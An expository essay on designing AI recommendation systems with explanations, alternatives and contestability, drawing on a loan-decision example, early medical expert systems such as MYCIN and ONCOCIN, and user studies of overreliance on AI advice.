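# Explanation, alternatives and contestability as design requirements for AI recommendations

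## What the three requirements ask of a recommending system

Explanation, alternatives and contestability are properties that designers, researchers and lawmakers ask of AI systems that make recommendations. A recommendation here is an AI output that proposes a choice a person may accept or reject, such as a diagnosis for a doctor to confirm, a post for a reader to open or skip, or a decision on a loan. A system meets the three requirements if it gives the reasons for its output, offers more than one option, and lets people disagree without being disadvantaged.

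Suppose a man applies to a bank for a loan of 15,000 euros. A loan officer types his details into a scoring model, and her screen shows one word, "reject". She can follow the recommendation or override it, but the screen gives her little basis for either choice. An explanation would state the reason for the recommendation, perhaps that the man's debts pulled his score below the bank's pass mark. Alternatives would show her other options, such as lending him 9,000 euros or asking for a guarantor. Contestability would give her a working way to disagree, which means a control that changes the decision and a manager who does not hold its use against her.

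The officer is the user, the person who receives the recommendation and decides. The applicant is the decision subject, the person her decision is about, and he may never see the system. Someone scrolling through a social-media feed is both. The officer needs an explanation to judge whether to trust this particular output, while the applicant needs one to find out whether the bank treated him properly and what he can do about it. She objects before the decision, as part of her job, while he objects afterwards, from outside the bank. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a paper on public defenders who face AI evidence in court, draws a similar distinction. A confidence level may help both users and decision subjects, but an account of how an organisation reached its decision mainly helps decision subjects and their advocates. A bank could therefore meet all three requirements for its officer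 without meeting any of them for the applicant.

### Explanation

An explanation is information about why the system gave a particular output. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, notes that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. It is more useful to ask which question an explanation answers, and the survey lists several: how, why, why not, what if, how to and what else.

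A "why" question usually implies a comparison. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on philosophy and cognitive science, gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what the asker expected instead (the foil). People often leave the foil unspoken. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the foil is drinking nothing. If the foil is drinking tea, the asker needs a different answer, "because he hates tea".

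The same thing happens at the bank. The applicant's debts explain why the model's output was "reject" rather than "accept", but not why it was "reject" rather than "refer to a senior colleague". The reason for that might be that the bank refers only applications within 20 points of the pass mark, and this one fell 40 short. A designer who puts a single explanation on the screen is guessing which alternative, or foil, the officer has in mind, and may guess wrong.

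*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. So if the applicant compares himself with a colleague who earns the same salary and got the loan, his salary cannot explain the refusal, though his debts can. The paper also reports the dissent of another philosopher, Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could account for this if they were. A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, since a contrastive answer covers one case and is simpler to produce than a complete account of the model.

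Three kinds of information that might appear beside the word "reject" are:

- a feature attribution: "Average applicant 620. Debts of 11,400 euros: −75. Eleven months in current job: −30. No missed payments: +45. Score 560, pass mark 600."
- a counterfactual explanation: "With debts of 5,000 euros instead of 11,400, this application would have passed."
- a confidence score: "Reject, confidence 72%."

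A feature attribution gives the amount by which each input raised or lowered the output, and here the amounts add up to the score. It describes only the model, so the figure of −75 is not evidence that debt would make this man default, or even that he has the debt.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a paper on smart environments, defines it more practically, as what someone could have done differently to get the outcome they wanted. An explanation can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, being ten years older may be the smallest change that would have changed the output, but nobody can act on that.

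Unlike the rest of the group, the confidence score gives no reason for the rejection. If the model's scores are well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 outputs with a score of 72% are right. That may be just what an officer with forty files needs to know to choose which ones to read closely.

### Alternatives

Alternatives are two or more options for the user to choose from, instead of a single best answer. If a model can only output "accept" or "reject", this requirement adds almost nothing, because the loan officer already knows the other answer exists. It starts to matter when someone adds further options, such as lending 9,000, lending 15,000 with a guarantor, or waiting for three more payslips.

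These options are other things the bank could do with the same applicant, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes how the applicant would have to differ to get another result under the bank's existing rule. The kind of option also varies by field. A doctor's list of possible diseases contains competing answers to a factual question, so adding a disease the patient does not have helps only if it prompts a useful check. The officer's list contains courses of action, several of which might be acceptable to both the bank and the applicant. The applicant benefits only if the officer tells him about them.

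### Contestability

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) defines contestability as the ability to challenge and question AI decisions, so that users and affected parties can seek redress or a review. A challenge is useful only if it has a real chance of changing the result. The term "contestability" can refer to at least three arrangements, and writers do not always say which they mean.

One form of contestability is correction during use. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021), which gathers the views of designers and developers, describes its simplest version, in which users can override a recommendation and the system may give them an explicit option to disagree. For example, the officer might change "reject" to "accept", or correct a wrong figure and run the model again.

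Contesting a decision can also mean appealing it after it is made. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes "designing for contestability", which lets expert users explore a system and give it feedback so that decisions improve, from "designing for contestation", which gives decision subjects the means to appeal. An appeal may not need interactive software, and for some decisions it would be inappropriate for the subject to operate the system at all. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions responding to a discussion paper on Australia's AI ethics framework, and most of them described contestation as something that happens after the decision.

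The value of an appeal depends on the person who hears it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites Sarra's argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough without a real exchange between the decision subject and the people who control the system. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) adds that the human reviewer may have their own biases, and that the subject may lack the information needed to appeal.

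In the third sense of the word, a person can contest a decision when they have that missing information, meaning facts that would justify reversing it. The Australian submissions asked for notice of the decision and an explanation that would give the person grounds for a challenge. Under a similar OECD principle, quoted in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024), people adversely affected by a system should get plain information on the factors and logic behind its output so that they can challenge it.

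Suppose that the applicant learns that the bank counted debts of 11,400 euros. He paid off a car loan of 6,400 in March, so he owes 5,000. Now he has a ground for reversal, and by the bank's own counterfactual he should have passed. (Had the debts been real, the same sentence would only have told him what to pay down before trying again; that is recourse, which takes the refusal as correct.)

One clerk can correct a wrong debt figure on appeal. But no single appeal can settle an objection to the weight the model gives debt, because that weight applies to everyone. This is a good reason to accept the position of *Human intervention in automated decision-making* that a means of contesting should be required at every stage of a system's life, including development.

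A system can be interpretable without being contestable, though some of the material in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* treats the two as the same thing. The applicant may fully understand why he was refused and still have nobody to send his bank statement to.

### What "without penalty" covers

Disagreeing with a recommendation can take the officer more effort than accepting it, if accepting takes one click and an override takes a page of justification. It can delay her work, if each override waits two days for a manager's signature while her queue grows. It can lead to discipline, if the bank counts overrides against her in the yearly review. The applicant also faces effort and delay, since he has to collect documents and will lose a flat if the money comes a month late. He can lose service too, for instance if the bank freezes his overdraft while it looks into his complaint.

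"Without penalty" applies to all four. Reading a file takes time however the bank arranges its work, so the phrase cannot rule out every burden. But the bank does control how much more burdensome it makes disagreeing than agreeing.

### Overreliance, underreliance and a little arithmetic

Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Suppose that the model handles 100 applications and is right on 80, and that the officer, judging for herself, would be right on 12 of its 20 errors. If she always follows the model, the bank gets 80 decisions right. If she overrides it on exactly those 12, the total is 92. If she catches the 12 but also rejects 12 outputs that were correct, she is back at 80. In general:

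correct decisions = 80 + wrong outputs rejected − right outputs rejected

When there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output always gives the right one, so overriding the system improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. With ten possible diagnoses, someone can reject a wrong output and still choose another wrong one.

Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. The total of 92 counts as complementary if the officer would score less than that on her own. Suppose she would err on 12 of the 80 cases that the model gets right. She would then score 80 alone, the same as the model, but the pair could reach 92 because 12 of each one's errors are on cases that the other gets right. She would also make the model's other 8 errors, so correcting those would take something new, such as an explanation that exposes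 a false debt figure.

Nobody tells her which 12 recommendations to override. An explanation is supposed to help her find them, and experimenters have tried to measure whether it does. Freedom to disagree lets her act once she has found them. If penalties make her override only in the three clearest cases, the total drops from 92 to 83. The bank can fairly reply that penalties might also stop bad overrides, and that they would be worth keeping if they stopped all twelve bad ones and no good ones. The bank would have to find out which overrides a given penalty deters.

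In lending, a bank cannot count all the errors its officers make by following the system's recommendations. If an officer wrongly follows a recommendation to accept an applicant, the default appears in the bank's accounts, but if she wrongly follows one to reject him, the bank never learns that he would have repaid. His objection may be the only evidence of that error.

### What Microsoft's guidelines already ask

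Published guidelines for everyday software already covered much of this by 2019. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18 guidelines, five of which apply to the officer's screen. Under Guidelines 11 and 2, designers should make clear why the system did what it did and how well it performs. Guideline 10 covers what to do when the system is uncertain. Under Guidelines 8 and 9, the system should be easy to dismiss and correct.

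To check the list, 49 practitioners searched 20 popular products for places where each guideline was followed or broken. Guideline 11 had one of the highest counts of violations. Some products had no explanation, and others had a poor one. One tester complained that a navigation app labelled a route "best" without giving the criterion. Another, looking at an email program's list of factors, asked, "Do each of these affect it equally?" That tester wanted to know how much each factor contributed, which a feature attribution would show. Amershi and colleagues also concede that explanation is sometimes undesirable, since web authors would game a search engine that explained its ranking. Loan applicants could likewise game a score if it were explained to them.

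Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* has seven patterns for carrying out Guideline 11. One maps input attributes to outputs, which is close to feature attribution. Another, "What if?", has users change the inputs to see whether the decision changes. The officer could, for example, lower the debt figure and watch the score. *Make clear why the system did what it did* (Microsoft, 2021) warns that with any of the seven, the mere presence of an explanation can raise trust and so cause overreliance. In the arithmetic above, overreliance would move the officer from 92 towards 80.

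Microsoft's guidance on alternatives addresses uncertainty about what the user wants. *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of a phone assistant that asks "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", because asking is less trouble than calling the wrong person. *Pattern 10A* (2021) recommends setting a threshold of uncertainty below which the system acts without asking, putting the most probable option first when the set is large and open, letting the user request a fresh set, and watching for options that are irrelevant or too similar. In the loan case, it is already clear that the officer wants a decision. Her alternatives would have to come from uncertainty about which decision is best, which Guideline 10 does not address.

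Guidelines 8 and 9 come closest to letting users disagree without effort or penalty. In Microsoft's *Pattern 9A*, the user corrects a classification by switching it between two states, such as spam and not spam. The officer could change "reject" to "accept" in the same way, with little effort. But an interface guideline can do little if disagreeing requires a manager's signature or affects a yearly review, and none of the 18 guidelines covers people who never use the software.

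Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* presents its list as a prompt for discussion rather than a checklist, and expects designers to trade some guidelines off against others. The team developed and tested the guidelines on products with graphical interfaces, and expects that specialised, high-stakes uses may need additional ones. Loan decisions are plausibly such a use, and would first need a guideline that gives applicants a way to contest the decision.

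## MYCIN, ONCOCIN and the choice of who proposes first

In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that worked out which organism was probably causing a patient's infection, recommended antibiotics to the doctor and could explain its advice. The group's next program, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and was used in a working clinic. There, it proposed a treatment before the doctor did, which caused a problem that better explanations could not solve.

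### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules acquired from experts. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and round (a coccus), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

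The program chained backwards through these rules. It started from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and looked up the rules that could settle it. If one of those rules depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal with rules of its own. When no rule could supply the fact, the program prompted the doctor for it. It stored all this in a "history tree", with each new goal placed beneath the rule that required it.

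*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a session in which a doctor moves around this tree. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection also did not start in hospital, Rule 037 gives evidence of strength .8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The doctor types WHY again to move up a level, and the program replies that it needs the category for Rule 003, which can identify the organism.

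Typing HOW moves the doctor down the tree. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks the same about the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered. A doctor who had typed the wrong stain result could find the mistake this way.

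These explanations were easy to produce because the builders wrote every rule from a stock of 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it used. It could also give contrastive answers to some "why not" questions. The doctor supplied the foil, a different conclusion they had expected, and the program could report what had blocked the rules that would have led to it.

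But Rule 037 does not include the reason an infection acquired outside the hospital should point to Enterobacteriaceae. A doctor could check that MYCIN had followed the rule, but would already need to know some microbiology to judge whether the rule was any good. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a later analysis of MYCIN, argues for making explicit the "structural, strategic and support knowledge" that such rules leave out.

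Backward chaining also let the program control the conversation. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders chose it largely because the program could ask questions with one- or two-word answers, so it did not have to interpret free text. As a result, a doctor who knew the crucial fact at the start had to wait for the program to ask for it.

MYCIN never went into routine care. Its builders doubted that doctors felt they needed help choosing antibiotics. A doctor would also have had to find a terminal, log on and retype laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers, and a consultation could have taken 30 minutes to an hour. Without routine use, nobody found out whether WHY and HOW led to better prescriptions. The builders admit that they relied on intuition when they judged explanation to be crucial.

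### What 146 doctors asked for

In 1980 the group surveyed 146 doctors for Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors. The questionnaire included 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, which respondents rated on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

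| The system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physician users | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible, for access at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
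| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

(The table leaves out six statements with ratings between 0.64 and −0.08.)

The doctors rated explanation highest and did not insist on a program that never erred. These ratings fit together, since a doctor who expects some wrong advice needs a way to spot it. In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey likewise say the purpose of explanation is to let the user decide whether to follow a recommendation. The doctors gave their lowest rating to the program becoming the standard for acceptable practice. If it did, a doctor who departed from its advice might have to defend that choice to a hospital or a court.

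Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate. The survey is weak evidence for that, because it records what people said they wanted, and 46% of them had no experience with computers. Teach and Shortliffe concede in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to doctors across the country, though in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a markedly different result. The top statement concerns explanations to physicians, and the survey did not include patients. None of the 15 statements addressed whether the system should offer several treatments or wait for the doctor's own plan.

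### ONCOCIN and the cost of changing a dose

ONCOCIN went into limited use at Stanford's oncology clinic in May 1981. It covered patients in chemotherapy trials, each of which followed a written protocol. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues explain in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* that doctors might want help because a protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages, a major centre might use 30 to 60 of them, and doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory.

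After examining a patient, the doctor entered the findings on a screen laid out like the clinic's paper flow sheet. This took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced filling in a form by hand. Meanwhile, the program worked out a treatment. It displayed the recommended doses in the right-hand column, with a brief justification for whichever dose the cursor was on.

The doctor could accept the treatment or change it, and the program recorded any changes for later review. In training sessions the team stressed that the doctor made the final decision. But the program requested a reason for even minor changes, such as a slight change in dose to allow a pill size that was more convenient for the patient. After doctors objected, the team's oncologists supplied a range of insignificant changes for each drug, and the program stopped requesting reasons for changes within that range. It also began to repeat the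 dose from the patient's last visit if that dose fell within the acceptable range.

Asking for a reason made disagreeing take slightly more effort. The requests had some merit, since unrecorded departures from a protocol can spoil the comparison that a trial exists to make. The ranges limited the requests to large changes, where a reason is most useful. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* does not report how often doctors changed a dose before or after the fix, so we cannot tell whether the requests had discouraged changes that would have helped patients.

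Even with the ranges, the program still made the first recommendation, and a doctor who disagreed had to override it. By 1983 two of the researchers, Langlotz and Shortliffe, were adapting ONCOCIN so that the doctor would enter a treatment plan first and the program would critique it, giving its own advice only on request. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* mentions this in a footnote to the story of the dose changes. Under this arrangement, a doctor who enters a dose of 140 milligrams when the program would have recommended 150 has not overridden anything and doesn't have to explain the choice, while the program has to give a reason if it objects.

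### Critiquing step by step

Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, distinguishes conventional expert systems, which take a description of a problem and produce a solution, from critiquing systems, which also take the user's proposed solution and comment on it.

Gertner's own field was the emergency care of gunshot and stab wounds. The University of Pennsylvania had built TraumAID, a program that listed recommended actions for such patients, but it was no longer useful once a doctor departed from the list. Gertner therefore added a critiquing part, TraumaTIQ. As an example of the kind of help she wanted, she describes a resident treating a patient with a bullet wound in the abdomen. The resident plans a CT scan to find the bleeding, followed by surgery. A senior surgeon points out that an ordinary X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet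 had travelled upwards.

To do the senior surgeon's job, a program first needs to know the resident's plan. TraumaTIQ infers the doctor's goals from the orders, so the doctor does not have to write out a plan. For example, an order for an abdominal CT scan suggests the doctor is looking for the source of the bleeding.

The program then compares this plan with the one TraumAID would follow. In this case it would find that the plan uses a slower procedure where a faster one would do and omits a chest X-ray. In other cases it might find actions that serve no recognised goal or actions in the wrong order.

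The system then has to select which differences to mention. TraumaTIQ estimates how much harm each error could do and applies thresholds. Gertner wanted it to leave out anything the doctor already knew, anything that was common knowledge among its users, and trivial differences of preference. ONCOCIN's dose ranges were a simple version of this filter.

Finally, the program turns what remains into a short comment in English, with enough justification to be convincing. Some time usually passes between ordering a scan and carrying it out, so a prompt comment can still lead the doctor to cancel the order.

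Gertner prefers this arrangement for two main reasons. Doctors may accept it more readily, since it leaves the main decision with them and interrupts only over significant problems. It also suits a field in which training and equipment differ and several plans may be acceptable, whereas a program that proposes one best plan makes every other acceptable plan look like a deviation.

ATTENDING, an earlier critiquing system, commented on an anaesthetist's proposed plan for an operation. In her dissertation, *Critiquing*, Gertner (1996) claims that TraumaTIQ's main advantage over earlier critiquing systems is that it can keep commenting while doctors are still planning and delivering care. An anaesthetist can usually settle a plan before the operation begins, but a trauma team revises its plan as the patient's condition changes.

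The evaluations of the Pennsylvania programs were encouraging but limited. A critic needs a good plan of its own. Expert judges rated TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4 of 97 cases, compared with 14 for the care that patients had actually received. TraumAID had the easier task, however, because nobody had to carry out its plans on a patient. To evaluate the comments, Gertner compared TraumaTIQ's output on 97 actual treatment plans with the comments of three trauma experts. TraumaTIQ produced 70.27% of the comments that at least two experts had made, and 48.3% of those that only one had made.

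So the program did better on the errors that experts agreed about, which are probably the ones most worth raising, but it still missed about three in ten of them. These percentages also don't count needless comments, so a program that objected to everything would score 100% on both. The comparison was retrospective, so it could not show whether doctors who saw the comments would have treated anyone differently. Shortliffe and Clancey had earlier listed seven steps for evaluating a medical adviser, from showing a need for it to showing that it is worth its cost. They found that most systems had reached only the second step, a comparison with experts. TraumaTIQ's evaluation was also at that step.

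### Thirty pilots and a line of storms

The case for critiquing rests partly on the belief that people examine a problem more carefully if they have not yet seen an answer. Later researchers tested this belief with other tasks. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested it on 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute aircraft around bad weather in four simulated flights. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program.

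In the first version the pilot sketched routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. The second version added a search tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot could set on turbulence and rain. The third version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route before the pilot had done anything.

The third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was designed so that the program would suggest a poor route. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so its route ran east between two severe thunderstorms that might grow and merge. A route to the west was better.

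| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Sketching and search tool | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Both tools and an automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The share choosing the poor route rose from 10% to 30% and then 40% as the computer did more of the proposing. But the groups are very small, and the paper reports no significance test for these choices. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.30 when comparing 1 in 10 with 4 in 10. If the suggestion had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur in roughly three out of ten such experiments.

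The right-hand column shows that nearly all the pilots who were given a suggestion also worked out other routes, so they didn't simply accept it. Several drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence near its end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the suggested route without checking it as closely. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behaviour, and they have a point, because the label describes the result but doesn't tell a designer where the pilot's checking stopped.

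The first flight shows more clearly what sketching changed. Every pilot went north of the storm, and all the chosen routes were reasonable. But 18 of the 20 pilots who could have the computer find a route took the one it found, while only two of the ten sketchers chose that route. This difference was statistically significant. Six sketchers kept further from the storm. They had built their routes one leg at a time and had to zoom in to choose each leg, which showed them how close the shorter route came to the forecast storm and led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong.

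None of the three versions was a critiquing system. The sketchers got figures for fuel and time, but no comment on whether their plan was sensible. The study therefore addresses who should propose first, but not whether a critique afterwards would have helped. The researchers suggest two changes. One is a warning when a route passes too close to a developing problem, which is nearly a critique. The other is to display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. They caution that pilots might then fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

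### What critiquing costs

A critiquing system needs a plan to work on, and making one takes effort and skill. On the third flight, two sketchers made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another chose one that used 24% more fuel than the western route. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which added about 3% to fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three of the sketchers had never looked at the wind display. Nineteen of the 20 pilots in the other groups took the better route north. TraumaTIQ avoids some of this effort by inferring a plan from orders the doctor has to give anyway, but it cannot help someone who has no idea what to order.

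A critique could have corrected the mistake on the second flight, with a comment such as "headwinds to the south; the northern route is eight minutes shorter". The third flight shows the other drawback, which is that the system has to determine which differences matter using the same knowledge that produced its own plan. If the flight program had waited for the pilot to choose the western route and then compared it with its own eastern one, it would have found moderate turbulence on the pilot's route and, because it treated the forecast as certain, none on its own. It would therefore have criticized the better plan. Its designers could raise the threshold for comments until that one disappeared, but this might also suppress the comment about the headwinds.

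## Law-school test questions and mazes as tests of explanation

To find out whether MYCIN's explanations improved prescriptions, researchers would have had to give some doctors a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation. By 2020 researchers had run many such experiments on other tasks, often online with paid participants, and had reported in several that explanations made people more accurate.

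In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% of the time with an explained recommendation, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. With an AI that good, anything that gets people to accept more of its advice will raise their score, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

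### Matching the AI to the people

Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They hired online crowd workers. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, a second did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 four-option reasoning questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The AI, a language model called RoBERTa, scored 84% on both sets of reviews and 65% on the LSAT questions.

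The experiments involved 1,626 people, with about 100 in each condition of each task. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, with no explanation. The remaining groups saw the recommendation, the confidence and one of these:

- an explanation of the top answer, which highlighted the words in a review that supported it or, for the LSAT, gave an argument of up to two sentences
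- an explanation of the top two answers, which added the case for the runner-up
- an adaptive explanation, which added the case for the runner-up only when the AI was unsure (for the reviews, when its confidence fell below about 89%).

On the LSAT, the right answer might not be among the AI's top two choices, and prediction sets are a way of controlling how often that happens. The researchers could not find a program that wrote sensible explanations of LSAT answers, so one of them wrote the explanations by hand, including persuasive arguments for wrong answers. For the reviews, they also tested adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases, in case the automatic highlights were poor.

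In the main experiment, people working alone averaged 82% on the beer reviews. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence averaged 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. Every assisted group achieved this complementary performance on all three tasks. Compared with people working alone, the group that saw only the recommendation and confidence did 2.2% better on the book reviews and 20.1% better on the LSAT.

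Adding explanations did not measurably improve results. Beer-review participants who also saw an explanation of the top answer averaged 88%, compared with 89% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The other two tasks showed no clear difference either. Adaptive explanations did no better than confidence alone, and hand-picked phrases did no better than automatically selected ones.

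The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews, explaining the top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, this means people accepted more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong. Accuracy on the LSAT changed in the same way. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough for people to learn to distrust it. They could learn this because they saw after each review whether they had been right, which a loan officer's screen cannot show.

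The benefit of the confidence score is easier to explain. The AI made eight errors on each set of reviews, and seven of them fell in the half where its confidence was lower. Someone who accepted all the advice in the upper half and ignored it in the lower half, where they got 82% right by themselves, would score 89% overall, the same as the beer-review participants. One participant described a similar rule for using advice from the AI, which was called Marvin in the experiment: "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." The rule can't fully explain the results, since it predicts a larger gain on the book reviews than people made.

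On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw hand-picked adaptive explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. However, the explanations did not make people significantly more accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about the 1980 ranking in which 146 doctors put explanation first.

These results come from crowd workers and a 2019 language model. A current model would probably answer far more than 65% of these LSAT questions correctly, so anyone repeating the study would need harder questions or more skilled people to make the two similarly accurate again.

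### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why explanations had made so little difference. Judging a written argument for an LSAT answer takes about as much effort as answering the question. Someone who wants to save effort will therefore skip the argument and either accept the answer or work it out alone. In their account, people weigh the effort of each approach against what they expect to gain from it. They do not give a formula, but a simple version would be to check a recommendation only if

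chance of error × loss from an error > effort of checking

The loan officer's model is wrong on 20 of every 100 applications. If a wrong decision costs the bank 300 euros on average, accepting a recommendation unchecked costs it 0.2 × 300 = 60 euros on average. If an hour of her time costs 30 euros, a check is worth making when it takes her less than two hours.

| File and explanation | Cost of checking without the explanation | Cost of checking with it | Effect |
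|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated file, explanation that points to the evidence | 90 euros | 5 euros | She starts checking |
| Complicated file, long written explanation | 90 euros | 75 euros | She still accepts unchecked |
| Simple file, explanation that points to the evidence | 15 euros | 5 euros | She checks either way |

If errors cost 600 euros instead of 300, she should check even the complicated file with no explanation, because the expected loss of 120 euros is more than the 90 euros that checking costs. A confidence score changes the estimated probability of error. If the score gives a particular recommendation only a 4% chance of being wrong, and an error costs 300 euros, the expected loss falls to 12 euros, and she can leave a simple file unchecked unless the explanation makes checking quicker.

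However, these are the bank's losses, and the officer may be weighing her own instead. Wrong refusals never come to light, so they may do her almost no harm. If so, she has little reason to read even a short explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes because they needed a task whose difficulty they could adjust. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the true one. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in pilot studies. For some participants, the screen also highlighted the path the AI had supposedly taken. When the recommendation was wrong, this path went through a wall.

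In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance on 10 by 10 mazes. On 50 by 50 mazes, it made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Both results fit the account, since people can easily check a small maze without help. The researchers had also expected 25 by 25 mazes to be hard enough for the path to help, but they found no clear improvement. They suggest that these mazes were too easy, which may be right.

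Their second study compared the highlighted path with a written one ("left, up, right..."). Both contain the same information, but the written path is slow to follow. People who got the written version accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. In another study, overreliance fell when the reward for each correct answer was raised from 1 cent to 50 cents. Highlighted paths again helped on the hardest mazes.

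In a small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version were each recommended a wrong exit three times, and none of them ever accepted one. If the true rate of overreliance were 5% and the decisions were independent, all 45 decisions would still be correct about one time in ten. So the design clearly helped, but the study can't show that it eliminates overreliance.

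Explanations were most likely to help in the mazes, because every wrong recommendation came with a visible fault. A real system's reasons for a wrong recommendation can look sensible, as the hand-written arguments for wrong LSAT answers did. The path is also an unusual kind of explanation because it shows, like a proof, that an exit can be reached, and a person can use it without knowing anything about how the AI works.

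### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

This feature of the maze path is central to a theory in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) by Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on Bansal's experiments. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommended answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation is faithful to the AI's actual reasoning.

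Fok compares mazes to a class of mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check once someone proposes a solution. Highlighted text can also make an AI's answer quick to check. If someone asks where Einstein was born, the AI can answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, and the person only has to read that sentence. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise of the special effects, the person still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

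To support the theory, Fok lists 29 comparisons from published studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and the person and AI did not achieve complementary performance, which means doing better together than either does alone. In five, including the mazes, the explanation allowed verification and they achieved complementary performance. In the other three, which include the reviews and the LSAT questions, they also achieved it, although in Fok's view the explanations did not allow verification. Confidence scores had produced the same benefit without explanations, so these cases don't count against the theory.

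The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they judged whether each explanation allowed verification, and some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they could have judged that explanations of LSAT answers allow verification, since each question has a definite answer and a careful reader can test an argument for it. The results are also open to dispute. One of the five successes is a study of quiz players, which Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed as a case without complementary performance because the AI outperformed top players.

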